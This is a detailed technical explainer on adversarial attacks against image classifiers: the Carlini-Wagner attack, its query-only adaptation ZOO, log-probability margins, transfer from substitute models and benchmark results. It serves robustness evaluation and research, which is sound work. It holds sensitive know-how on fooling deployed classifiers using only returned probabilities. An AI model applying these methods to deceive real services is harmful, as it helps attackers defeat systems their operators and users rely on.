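# The Carlini and Wagner attack without gradients: log-probability margins and zeroth-order coordinate descent

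## What is the attack for, and what can the attacker see?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label for it, usually with a probability for every possible label. Small, deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the classifier return the wrong label. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is a method of finding such changes using only the classifier's outputs. The attacker sends the classifier slightly different versions of a picture and compares the returned probabilities to work out which way to change each pixel. Zeroth-order optimisation means minimising a function by evaluating it, without access to its derivatives.

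The method adapts the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. That attack reads the raw scores that the network computes just before its probabilities, and uses backpropagation, a calculation that runs through the model's weights, to find how each pixel affects those scores. An outsider who can only submit images and see the returned probabilities can do neither. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) replaces the hidden scores with logarithms of the returned probabilities, and backpropagation with slopes measured from pairs of nearby queries.

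### A small classifier

Suppose a neural network sorts 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits into the classes 3, 5 and 8. Each picture is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network passes this list through layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the logits for a picture x are written Z(x). A picture of a 3 might have logits of 5 for class 3, 1 for class 5 and 3 for class 8.

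Logits can have any size and sign. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities F(x) by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

Fₖ(x) = exp(Zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The three exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 20.1. They add up to 171.2, so the probabilities are 0.867 for class 3, 0.016 for class 5 and 0.117 for class 8. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is class 3.

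Any number that depends on the output, such as the probability of class 8, has a gradient with respect to the picture. This gradient is a list of 784 slopes, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the number would rise if that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation computes all 784 slopes in one sweep, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output back to the pixels. Each step uses the weights of the layer it passes through, so an attacker needs the weights to run it.

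An adversarial example is a picture close to the original that the classifier labels wrongly. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as making a 3 be classified as an 8. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The shortcut saves little computation with three classes, but considerably more with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs.

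Both attacks use L2 distortion to measure how close the altered picture is to the original. This is the Euclidean distance between the two pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L2 distortion of 1. Changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each also gives 1, but is much harder to spot. Carlini and Wagner used this measure largely because earlier work had. They did not argue that it matches human perception, and thought that no existing measure did so perfectly.

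### Levels of access

A query is one input sent to the model and the output it returns. What that output contains decides which attacks are possible.

| Type of attack | What the attacker gets for the picture of a 3 |
|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, the logits (5, 1, 3) and exact gradients |
| Score-based | The probabilities 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117 |
| Decision-based | The label "3" |
| No queries | Nothing from the target model |

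ZOO is a score-based attack. It needs the numerical scores the model assigns to the classes, but not the model's weights, training data or design. If the model returns only a label, a tiny change to one pixel will almost always leave that label unchanged, so the measured slope will be zero.

People use "black-box" for everything below the first row of the table, which causes some confusion. The US standards agency NIST (2025) groups labels and confidences under "query access". Chen and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who may query freely, and call the last row "no-box". *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who sends the target no queries while preparing an attack. A success rate for "black-box attacks" therefore means little without knowing what the attacker could see.

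In December 2017, researchers already disagreed about whether an attacker could realistically expect to see a model's probabilities. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, thought that real applications rarely expose them, and built an attack that needs only labels. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, pointed to commercial services from IBM, Google and Clarifai that returned them to any customer. Score-based attacks typically need fewer queries than decision-based ones and succeed more often, according to Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

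### Substitute models and transfer

Before 2017, an attacker without the weights usually built a copy of the model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) developed the method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company whose online service trained models automatically and returned only labels. The attacker collects a few pictures, queries the target for their labels, and trains their own network, called the substitute, on the results (newer work, such as the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), uses "surrogate"). For each picture in the set, the attacker then shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction given by the substitute's gradient, adds the shifted picture to the set, asks the target to label it, and retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100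 hand-drawn digits into 6,400 labelled pictures. The group had also tried random noise as training pictures, but substitutes could not learn from it.

The attacker owns the substitute, so they can run any white-box attack on it. They then hope that the altered pictures transfer, meaning that the target mislabels them too. In the MetaMind experiment, the substitutes were less accurate than the target, which labelled about 95% of test digits correctly. One substitute, built from the hand-drawn digits, got 67% right. Another, built from 150 images out of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, got 81%. The target still mislabelled 78.72% of the altered digits from the first substitute and 84.24% from the second.

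These changes were easy to see, though. The attack could alter every pixel by 0.3, which allows an L2 distortion of up to 8.4 on a 784-pixel picture. As the changes grew, the target's labels became concentrated in two classes, 4 and 8, so the attack would have been little use to someone who wanted a 3 classified as a 7.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how well adversarial examples transfer between larger models. They made examples for one of five ImageNet networks and tested them on the other four. Untargeted examples mostly transferred, and the second network labelled only 5% to 39% of the pictures correctly, depending on the pair. Targeted examples almost never transferred. The second network gave the attacker's chosen label for 0% to 4% of the pictures, and larger distortions did not help. Optimising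 against four networks at once and testing on the fifth raised the targeted success rate to between 11% and 46%, but the changes to the pictures were more visible.

The low-distortion examples that Liu and colleagues made also transferred poorly to other networks, though they still worked on the network they were made for. This is a problem for anyone who wants the smallest change that works, as Carlini and Wagner did.

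Geometry explains some of this. Around any picture is a region of similar pictures that a given network labels correctly. When Liu and colleagues plotted these regions for one photograph, the edges lined up well across networks, so a change that leaves the region in one model tends to leave it in the others. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack must also reach a region with the chosen label. On the flat slices through the space of pictures that the group plotted, at most 21 of the 1,000 labels appeared, and far from the centre the labels differed between networks. The networks' gradients were also nearly at right angles to each other, so moving in the direction that changes one model's output fastest has little effect on another's.

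Papernot and colleagues had reported that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. The two results are probably compatible, because the earlier substitutes were small digit models trained on the target's labels, whereas Liu and colleagues compared large networks trained separately.

Chen and colleagues used the substitute method as their baseline and gave it an advantage by using a substitute with the same architecture as the target. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on the substitute, and 26.74% of the resulting targeted examples worked on the MNIST target. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 5.3% worked. ZOO, applied directly to the targets, succeeded nearly every time. Chen and colleagues did not run the baseline on ImageNet because they judged that training a substitute with enough capacity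 would take too many resources.

The exact size of that gap should be treated with some caution. With the simpler one-step attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, the baseline reached 40.6% on untargeted MNIST examples, about half of what they had reported against MetaMind's model. The target models differed, and transfer is sensitive to such differences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a public contest, puts the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%. More recently, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that a favourable choice of surrogate can by itself produce high targeted rates, if the test allows large enough changes. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed on the target, a shortcoming it attributes to known black-box attacks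 generally.

A substitute still has one advantage over ZOO, because once the attacker has it, making further adversarial examples takes no more queries, while ZOO has to start again with every picture.

### Where ZOO came from, and who uses such attacks

Pin-Yu Chen, Huan Zhang, Yash Sharma, Jinfeng Yi and Cho-Jui Hsieh, of IBM Research and the University of California, Davis, released ZOO in August 2017 and presented it that November at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already used returned probabilities to search greedily for influential pixels in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), and Bhagoji and colleagues published an attack based on measured slopes in December 2017. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, lists ZOO as one of the first accepted works to craft adversarial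 examples by querying the target.

People who build and test classifiers study these attacks because robustness is hard to prove. Carlini and Wagner write that one can assess it either by trying to prove a lower bound, a distance within which no change to the picture alters the label, or by attacking the model to obtain an upper bound. If an attack finds an adversarial example at an L2 distortion of 1.5, the nearest one is no further away than that. A failed attack gives no bound, because the search may have been too weak. They tested defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their stronger attacks succeeded on every picture they tried. Brendel and colleagues likewise blamed weak attacks for premature claims of robustness.

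A query-based attack gives evaluators a second test of robustness that works differently from white-box attacks. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a network's training data, usually takes those examples from white-box attacks, and Chen and colleagues suggested ZOO as an independent indicator of the resulting network's robustness. A query-based attack can also help expose gradient masking, where a defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This does not always work, because some defences also spoil numerical estimates of the gradient, as Brendel and colleagues noted.

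The concern is more immediate for the operator of an online service. NIST recommends white-box attacks for testing a system against the worst case, and describes black-box attacks as the most practical because attackers use the same interface as ordinary customers.

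## How does the original Carlini and Wagner attack work?

Call the original picture x₀, the altered picture x and the chosen wrong label t. Carlini and Wagner want the x that solves this problem:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖², such that the classifier labels x as t and every pixel of x lies between 0 and 1

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the L2 distortion. Squaring it does not change which picture is closest, and it makes the slopes easier to calculate.

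Gradient descent repeatedly moves each pixel a little in whichever direction lowers the objective. It can't use the label requirement directly, because the label has a slope of zero almost everywhere. For example, the picture of a 3 had logits of 5, 1 and 3 for classes 3, 5 and 8. A small change that brings the logits for 3 and 8 to 4.9 and 3.1 is progress towards an 8, but the label is still 3.

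### Turning the label into a penalty

Carlini and Wagner replace the label requirement with a function f that measures how far the classifier is from choosing t, and add it to the objective:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x, t), with every pixel of x between 0 and 1

The trade-off constant c is a positive number that sets the weight of f against the size of the change. For f, they compared seven candidates and settled on the margin loss:

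f(x, t) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x) − Zₜ(x), −κ )

The inner part is the largest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. For the picture of a 3 with target 8, this gap is 5 − 3 = 2. If a change to the picture makes the three logits 3.9, 1 and 4.1, the gap is −0.2 and the label is 8. The gap is negative exactly when the target has the largest logit, and therefore the largest probability. Unlike the label, the gap changes gradually as the pixels change, so gradient descent can reduce it.

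The outer part stops f from falling below −κ (kappa). With κ = 0, f equals the gap until the target's score matches the highest score among the other classes, and then stays at zero. Its slope is then zero too, so only the squared distance affects the next step, which moves the picture back towards the original. The search therefore settles close to the boundary. Without the limit, f would keep falling as the target's lead grew, and the attack would keep changing a picture that the classifier already mislabelled.

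With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target class's logit leads every other logit by κ. If κ = 5, the logit for class 8 must exceed the others by 5, which makes an 8 about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. This usually takes a larger change to the picture, so Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they attack a model directly. They raise it when the adversarial examples need to transfer to another model.

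To test this, they trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training set, made adversarial examples for one and tried them on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second model used defensive distillation, κ had to be 40 for the share to reach 100%. These results fit the finding of Liu and colleagues that low-distortion examples transfer poorly, since an example that only just crosses one model's boundary may well not cross another's.

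### Choosing the trade-off constant

A simplified case shows what c does. Suppose the gap starts at 2 and falls by 4 for each unit of L2 distortion, so the label changes at a distortion of 0.5. At distortion d, the objective is d² + c(2 − 4d) before that point and d² after it. The first expression is lowest at d = 2c. With c = 0.1, the search stops at a distortion of 0.2, where the gap is still 1.2 and the label has not changed. With c at 0.25 or more, the search reaches 0.5 and the attack succeeds.

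In this idealised case, making c even larger does no harm. The same would be true of any picture if the optimiser were perfect, because with κ = 0 every adversarial example with label t has f = 0, so the objective ranks them by distance alone. But Carlini and Wagner explain that when c is large, the first steps of gradient descent follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of distance. The search can then reach the boundary much further from the original than necessary.

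Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but with more distortion. They concluded that the best choice is often the smallest c that works. The solution at that c was within 5% of the best one the attack found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. The true nearest adversarial example could be closer still.

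The best value of c also varies widely between pictures. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32) for MNIST digits. Attacks on adversarially trained models often needed higher values. The attack therefore runs a binary search over c for each picture. It carries out the whole optimisation with one value, then tries a larger value if the attack failed or a smaller one if it succeeded, and repeats this to narrow the range.

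The attack is slow. When Carlini and Wagner compared their candidate losses, they tried 20 values of c per picture and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each, or 200,000 steps in all. Rony and colleagues used nine values and stopped each run early if it ceased to improve, but still needed an average of 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet.

Their own attack does not use c. It holds the altered picture at a fixed distance from the original while moving it towards a wrong label, then shrinks the distance by 5% if the picture is adversarial and increases it by 5% if not. On MNIST, 100 gradient computations brought the average distortion within 5% of the Carlini and Wagner attack's. On ImageNet, 300 were enough to beat that attack, with an average untargeted distortion of 0.37 compared with 0.47. So the long search over c does not guarantee the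 closest adversarial example, at least on large images.

### Keeping the pixels in range

Every pixel value must lie between 0 and 1, a requirement called a box constraint. Ordinary gradient descent does not enforce this constraint and may push a white pixel's value above 1. Carlini and Wagner tested three ways to enforce it.

Projected gradient descent takes a normal step and then resets any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. This can work badly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because that information doesn't account for the reset.

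Clipped gradient descent lets stored pixel values leave the valid range, but clips them to that range before calculating f. If a stored value rises to 1.3, the classifier receives 1. It still receives 1 if the value falls to 1.2, so the slope of f for that pixel is zero and the search can get stuck, even if a darker pixel would help.

The change of variables replaces each pixel xᵢ with a new variable wᵢ:

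xᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The S-shaped function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1, so xᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The optimiser can change w by any amount without producing an invalid picture. The slope of xᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is small near black and white but never zero between them. Carlini and Wagner describe the method as a smoothed version of clipping that avoids its flat spots.

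Carlini and Wagner chose tanh for the final attack, but their measurements do not show that it works better than projection. With the margin loss and randomly chosen targets on MNIST, clipping produced about 18% more distortion than tanh, and projection about 2% less. Tanh has the practical advantage of removing the constraint, so any standard optimiser will work.

### Running the search

Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of each variable's recent slopes and squared slopes and uses them to set the size of that variable's next step. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases it reached 95% of the best result within 1,000 steps, a tenth of the number they allowed.

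Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, the attack can run gradient descent from several random starting points, for a fixed number of steps each. It draws these points from a ball around the original picture whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

The last step turns the result into an image file. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attack multiplies each value by 255 and rounds it. Rounding can undo very small changes. An ImageNet picture for Google's Inception v3 classifier has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. An L2 distortion of 0.32 spread evenly over all of them would change each by about 0.0006. Rounding would erase this, because it removes any change smaller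 than half a brightness level, or about 0.002. Real changes are uneven, so some survive. If rounding spoils the attack, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time, keeping every value a whole number, until the attack works again. This repair never failed in their experiments, and their success rates count only the rounded pictures.

### Results in 2017 and since

Carlini and Wagner presented the attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. They tested it on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using networks with 99.5% and 80% test accuracy. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 images that Inception v3 labelled correctly, and tried 100 random target classes rather than all 999 incorrect ones. The L2 attack succeeded in every test.

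| Dataset | Average L2 distortion, easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Typical change per pixel value, random target (brightness levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.5 |

The last column divides the L2 distortion by the square root of the number of pixel values to compare small and large images more fairly. By this measure, the ImageNet changes were about a thirtieth the size of the MNIST ones. The CIFAR-10 figure for the easiest target somewhat understates the distortion needed, because the network already mislabelled about a fifth of those images and they needed no change. DeepFool, an earlier untargeted attack, needed average distortions of 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet.

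Newer white-box attacks outperform this one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per picture. An attack scored 100% if, for every picture, it matched the smallest distortion that any of the attacks had found. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, the three best L2 versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack scored about 96%, against 98.9% for the leader. On a model with a certified defence, which mathematically guarantees some robustness, versions of the attack scored between 44% and 60%, while the leader reached 88.7%. The attack ranked first for L2 distortion overall was one that Rony, who also co-wrote *AttackBench*, and colleagues proposed in 2018.

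The limit of 2,000 passes put the Carlini and Wagner attack at a disadvantage, since most versions run 10,000 steps for each value of c by default. Results also varied with the software, from 65% to 96% across the five L2 versions on the undefended model. Cinà and colleagues found that some code calculates the slopes of the two logits in the margin loss separately, which uses two backward passes per step instead of one. A weak result from the attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust, because it may reflect the implementation or the number of steps.

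### Where the attack needs the model's inside

At each step, Adam needs the slope of the whole objective with respect to every wᵢ. By the chain rule, and writing x₀ᵢ for the original value of pixel i, this is

[ 2(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) + c · ∂f/∂xᵢ ] · 2xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

The attacker can calculate almost all of this without the model, because they have both pictures, choose c, and can get the final factor from the tanh formula. The binary search needs only the predicted label to check whether an attack has succeeded.

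That leaves the margin loss f, which contains the logits Z(x), and its slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, which comes from backpropagation. Chen and colleagues set out to remove the need for logits and backpropagation.

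## Why can logarithms of probabilities stand in for the logits?

An outside attacker has neither the model's logits nor its gradients, but the logits are easier to do without. The margin loss uses only the difference between two logits, which the attacker can calculate exactly by subtracting the logarithms of the corresponding probabilities. The logits themselves can't be recovered from the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

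### The term that cancels

Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax turns its division into a subtraction:

log Fₖ(x) = Zₖ(x) − log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The last term, called the normalising term, depends on the picture but is the same for every class. It disappears when the attacker subtracts one class's log-probability from another's:

log Fᵢ(x) − log Fₜ(x) = Zᵢ(x) − Zₜ(x)

The picture of a 3 had logits of 5, 1 and 3, and its normalising term is log 171.2, or about 5.14. Subtracting this term from each logit gives log-probabilities of −0.14, −4.14 and −2.14. The gap between the log-probabilities of class 3 and class 8 is −0.14 + 2.14 = 2, the same as the gap between their logits.

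Subtracting one number from every logit also keeps them in the same order, so the target's strongest rival is the same class either way. Chen and colleagues use this loss for a targeted attack:

f(x, t) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log Fᵢ(x) − log Fₜ(x), −κ )

It has the same value as the Carlini and Wagner loss for every possible picture. Its slopes are the same too, and so are the pictures that minimise the objective for a given c and κ. For an untargeted attack, let s be the original label:

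f(x) = max( log Fₛ(x) − maxᵢ≠ₛ log Fᵢ(x), −κ )

This equals the original class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, with a minimum of −κ. The difference reaches zero when another class's logit matches the original's. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an untargeted attacker needs only the probabilities of the two most likely classes. A targeted attacker needs the probabilities of the target and of the most likely other class.

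The normalising term cancels only when one log-probability is subtracted from another. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) describes a way to train a copy of a model from its outputs. The method needs the individual logits, which it estimates by subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability. For the picture of a 3, that gives 2, −2 and 0 instead of 5, 1 and 3, because each estimate is the true logit minus the average of the true logits. The method assumes that this average is negligible in real networks. An attack based on the margin loss doesn't need this assumption, but it needs probabilities that are above zero and have enough digits.

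### Temperature changes only the scale

Some models divide their logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one makes them more extreme. The normalising term changes but still cancels, which leaves:

log Fᵢ(x) − log Fₜ(x) = (Zᵢ(x) − Zₜ(x)) / T

With T = 2, the probabilities for the picture of a 3 become 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, and the log-probability margin is 1 instead of 2. The attacker can recover the white-box objective by multiplying c by T and dividing κ by T. If κ is zero, only c has to change, and the attack already searches for c separately for each picture, so the attacker doesn't need to know the temperature.

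The same applies to a network that has learned unusually large logits. Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature and then runs it at a temperature of 1. When Carlini and Wagner used a training temperature of 100, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. In exact arithmetic, the log-probability margin would grow by the same factor and a smaller c would compensate. But in 32-bit arithmetic, most of the other classes' probabilities round to zero, and the attacker can't recover a logit difference from the logarithm of zero. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, observe that attacks using the logit margin avoid this problem, and that ZOO was not designed for distilled networks.

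The temperature must also stay the same between queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a varying factor, so the attacker's loss fluctuates even when the image has barely changed.

### Why plain probabilities work badly

Chen and colleagues rejected the plain probability margin, the best rival's probability minus the target's, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. That margin also falls to zero exactly when the two probabilities are equal, but they write that the logarithm lessens the dominance of one class while keeping the classes in order, and they call it essential to the attack. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) uses the same log-probability loss and gives the same reason.

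Suppose a picture has logits of 10, 2 and 0, and the second class is the target. The probabilities are about 0.99962, 0.00034 and 0.00005. The log-probability margin is 8, and the probability margin is about 0.9993. If a small change to the picture raises the second logit to 2.01, the log-probability margin falls by 0.01, while the probability margin falls by about 0.0000067, roughly 1,500 times less.

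Nearly all of the fall in the log-probability margin comes from a 1% rise in the target's tiny probability. A 1% rise in a probability raises its logarithm by about 0.01, whether the probability is 0.0003 or 0.3. The same rise changes a plain difference between probabilities only by the absolute increase, which is tiny when the probability is tiny.

This imbalance shrinks as the attack progresses. In the next table, the target's logit rises while the other two stay at 10 and 0. The last two columns give the rate at which each margin falls per unit increase in the target's logit.

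| Target's logit | Target's probability | Log-probability margin | Rate of fall, log-probability margin | Rate of fall, probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0003 | 8 | 1 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 6 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 4 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

While the target is still unlikely, the rate in the last column is about twice the target's probability. It therefore starts close to zero and rises more than 700-fold by the time the label changes.

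Bhagoji and colleagues instead say that the logarithm recovers the logits up to an additive constant, which cancels when two log-probabilities are subtracted. This cancellation argument is more complete than the explanation from Chen and colleagues, who describe an effect of using plain probabilities and correctly say that the logarithm reduces it. Chen and colleagues also present their loss as a new one inspired by the white-box loss, but for a softmax classifier the two are the same function.

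Any function that keeps the classes in order makes the loss reach zero at the right moment, but the logarithm works better because it exactly undoes the exponential in the softmax. Square roots also keep the order and give small probabilities more weight. But in the example with logits of 10, 2 and 0, raising the second logit by 0.01 would lower a margin of square roots by only about 0.00009.

### Seven losses tested with exact gradients

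Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses a year before ZOO, including the logit margin and the probability margin. They did not test a margin of log-probabilities, but their results for the logit margin apply to it because the softmax normalizer cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another.

The table gives their MNIST results with the tanh change of variables. Softplus is a smooth version of the floor at zero. The descriptions are in words because two of the printed formulas seem to contain errors: f₁ has the wrong sign, and f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

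| Loss | What it is based on | Success, random target | Average L2 distortion of successes, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | Probability margin | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| f₃ | Probability margin with softplus | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| f₄ | Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| f₅ | Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
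| f₆ | Logit margin | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | Logit margin with softplus | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is minus the logarithm of one class's probability. The four losses that use logits or a logarithm succeeded every time, while the three that use plain probabilities often failed. The probability margin had a lower average distortion than the logit margin (3.22 compared with 3.47), but its average covers only the 44% of attacks that worked, which were probably the easier ones. With projection instead of tanh, the probability margin succeeded 74% of the time, but its average distortion was 15.06, compared with 3.41 for the logit margin. The losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

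These attacks used backpropagation, so errors in measuring the slopes can't explain the failures. Carlini and Wagner blame the trade-off constant c. Their argument uses the distance between the original and changed pictures, not the squared distance. A small first step then lowers the attack's objective only if c times the fall in the loss is greater than the distance moved, so c must be larger than 1 divided by the loss's slope.

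Suppose the target's logit rises by 1 for each unit of distance. With the probability margin in the example, c must be about 1,500 for the search to start moving, but 2 would be enough near the boundary. If c stays at 1,500, distance will have almost no effect on the search there. With the log-probability margin, the slope is 1 throughout, so any c slightly above 1 is enough.

Real networks behave much like this example. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from 1,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to the corresponding adversarial examples, and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. When they let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c required with f₄ was 10⁶.

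Carlini and Wagner apply the argument explicitly to f₁ and f₄. It extends to f₂, which has the same flat start, but it fits f₁ less well. If f₁ is the ordinary cross-entropy for the target, its slope with respect to the target's logit is close to −1 when the target is unlikely, so the search should have no trouble starting. The search with f₁ did succeed every time, but with more distortion than with the other losses that always worked.

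### Cross-entropy and the margin with measured slopes

A score-based attacker has to measure how much the loss changes when a pixel changes, and there is little to measure if the loss barely moves. Bhagoji and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the logit margin under these conditions, calculating the margin from log-probabilities.

Their single-step attack measures the slope for every pixel value, then shifts each value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its slope. The shift was 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. The iterative attack takes many smaller steps within the same limits. They also ran each attack with exact gradients. The table gives success rates for Model A on MNIST and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10.

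| Attack | Cross-entropy, measured slopes | Margin, measured slopes | Cross-entropy, exact gradients | Margin, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted, single-step | 51.6% | 92.9% | 69.2% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, single-step | 49.1% | 86.0% | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| MNIST, untargeted, iterative | 75.0% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, iterative | 62.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
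| MNIST, targeted, single-step | 30.0% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, single-step | 23.8% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.5% |

With measured slopes, the margin did far better in every untargeted test. In the targeted tests, the two losses were almost equal.

This is probably because the two kinds of attack use different probabilities. Untargeted cross-entropy depends only on the original class's probability, which is usually close to 1. In the example with logits of 10, 2 and 0, raising the second logit by 0.01 changes the logarithm of the first class's probability by only 0.0000034. The logarithm doesn't help here because, for a number close to 1, it changes at about the same rate as the number itself. Targeted cross-entropy depends on the target's tiny probability, where the logarithm makes a large difference. The margin includes at least one small probability in both kinds of attack.

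Bhagoji and colleagues had this problem when choosing how far to move each pixel to measure the slope. A step of 0.01 was enough for the margin, but cross-entropy needed a step of 1.0. Smaller changes to a single pixel often left the cross-entropy exactly the same, so the measured slope was zero.

However, the attacks being compared differ in more than their loss. The cross-entropy attack measured the slope of the probability and then divided it by the probability. This is a valid way to get the slope of the logarithm, but the division changes little when the probability is close to 1. The step sizes also differed by a factor of 100. On MNIST, a step of 1.0 covers the whole range from black to white, so the result may be a poor estimate of the slope at the pixel's actual value.

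The single-step cross-entropy attack also changed the pictures less than the margin attack did, with an average L2 distortion of 3.3 against 6.1 on MNIST and 217 against 410 on CIFAR-10. The smaller distortion is probably another result of the lost slopes, since both attacks had the same limit per pixel and a pixel with a measured slope of zero doesn't move. In the iterative test on CIFAR-10, the margin attack had less distortion, 66 against 150, and still succeeded more often.

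The exact-gradient results help separate these effects. In the single-step test on MNIST, the margin led cross-entropy by 41 percentage points with measured slopes and by 21 with exact gradients, so about half of its lead did not come from measurement. On CIFAR-10, exact gradients cut the lead from 37 points to 4. In the iterative tests, the lead nearly vanished, which suggests that cross-entropy usually points in a useful direction but the attacker can't measure that direction well.

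*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) gives a mathematical reason for this. At a very low temperature, the gradients of cross-entropy and the Carlini and Wagner loss point in the same direction and differ only in size. The example is already close to this. Untargeted cross-entropy pushes the first logit down and the other two up, with 88% of the upward push going to the second logit, whereas the margin pushes only the second logit up. But the largest cross-entropy slope is only 0.0004.

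White-box attacks can also lose such small slopes. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 model for which the computed gradient of cross-entropy was zero for almost every pixel value, so a standard attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax made the estimate of the model's robustness much more accurate. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, likewise based their stronger attacks on the logits for two kinds of network that made highly confident predictions.

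### Choosing a rival class

The margin has another advantage in untargeted attacks because it pushes the original class down and the most probable other class up. Cross-entropy only pushes the original class down, and the probability that class loses can spread over many others. This difference may explain some of the lead that the margin kept with exact gradients.

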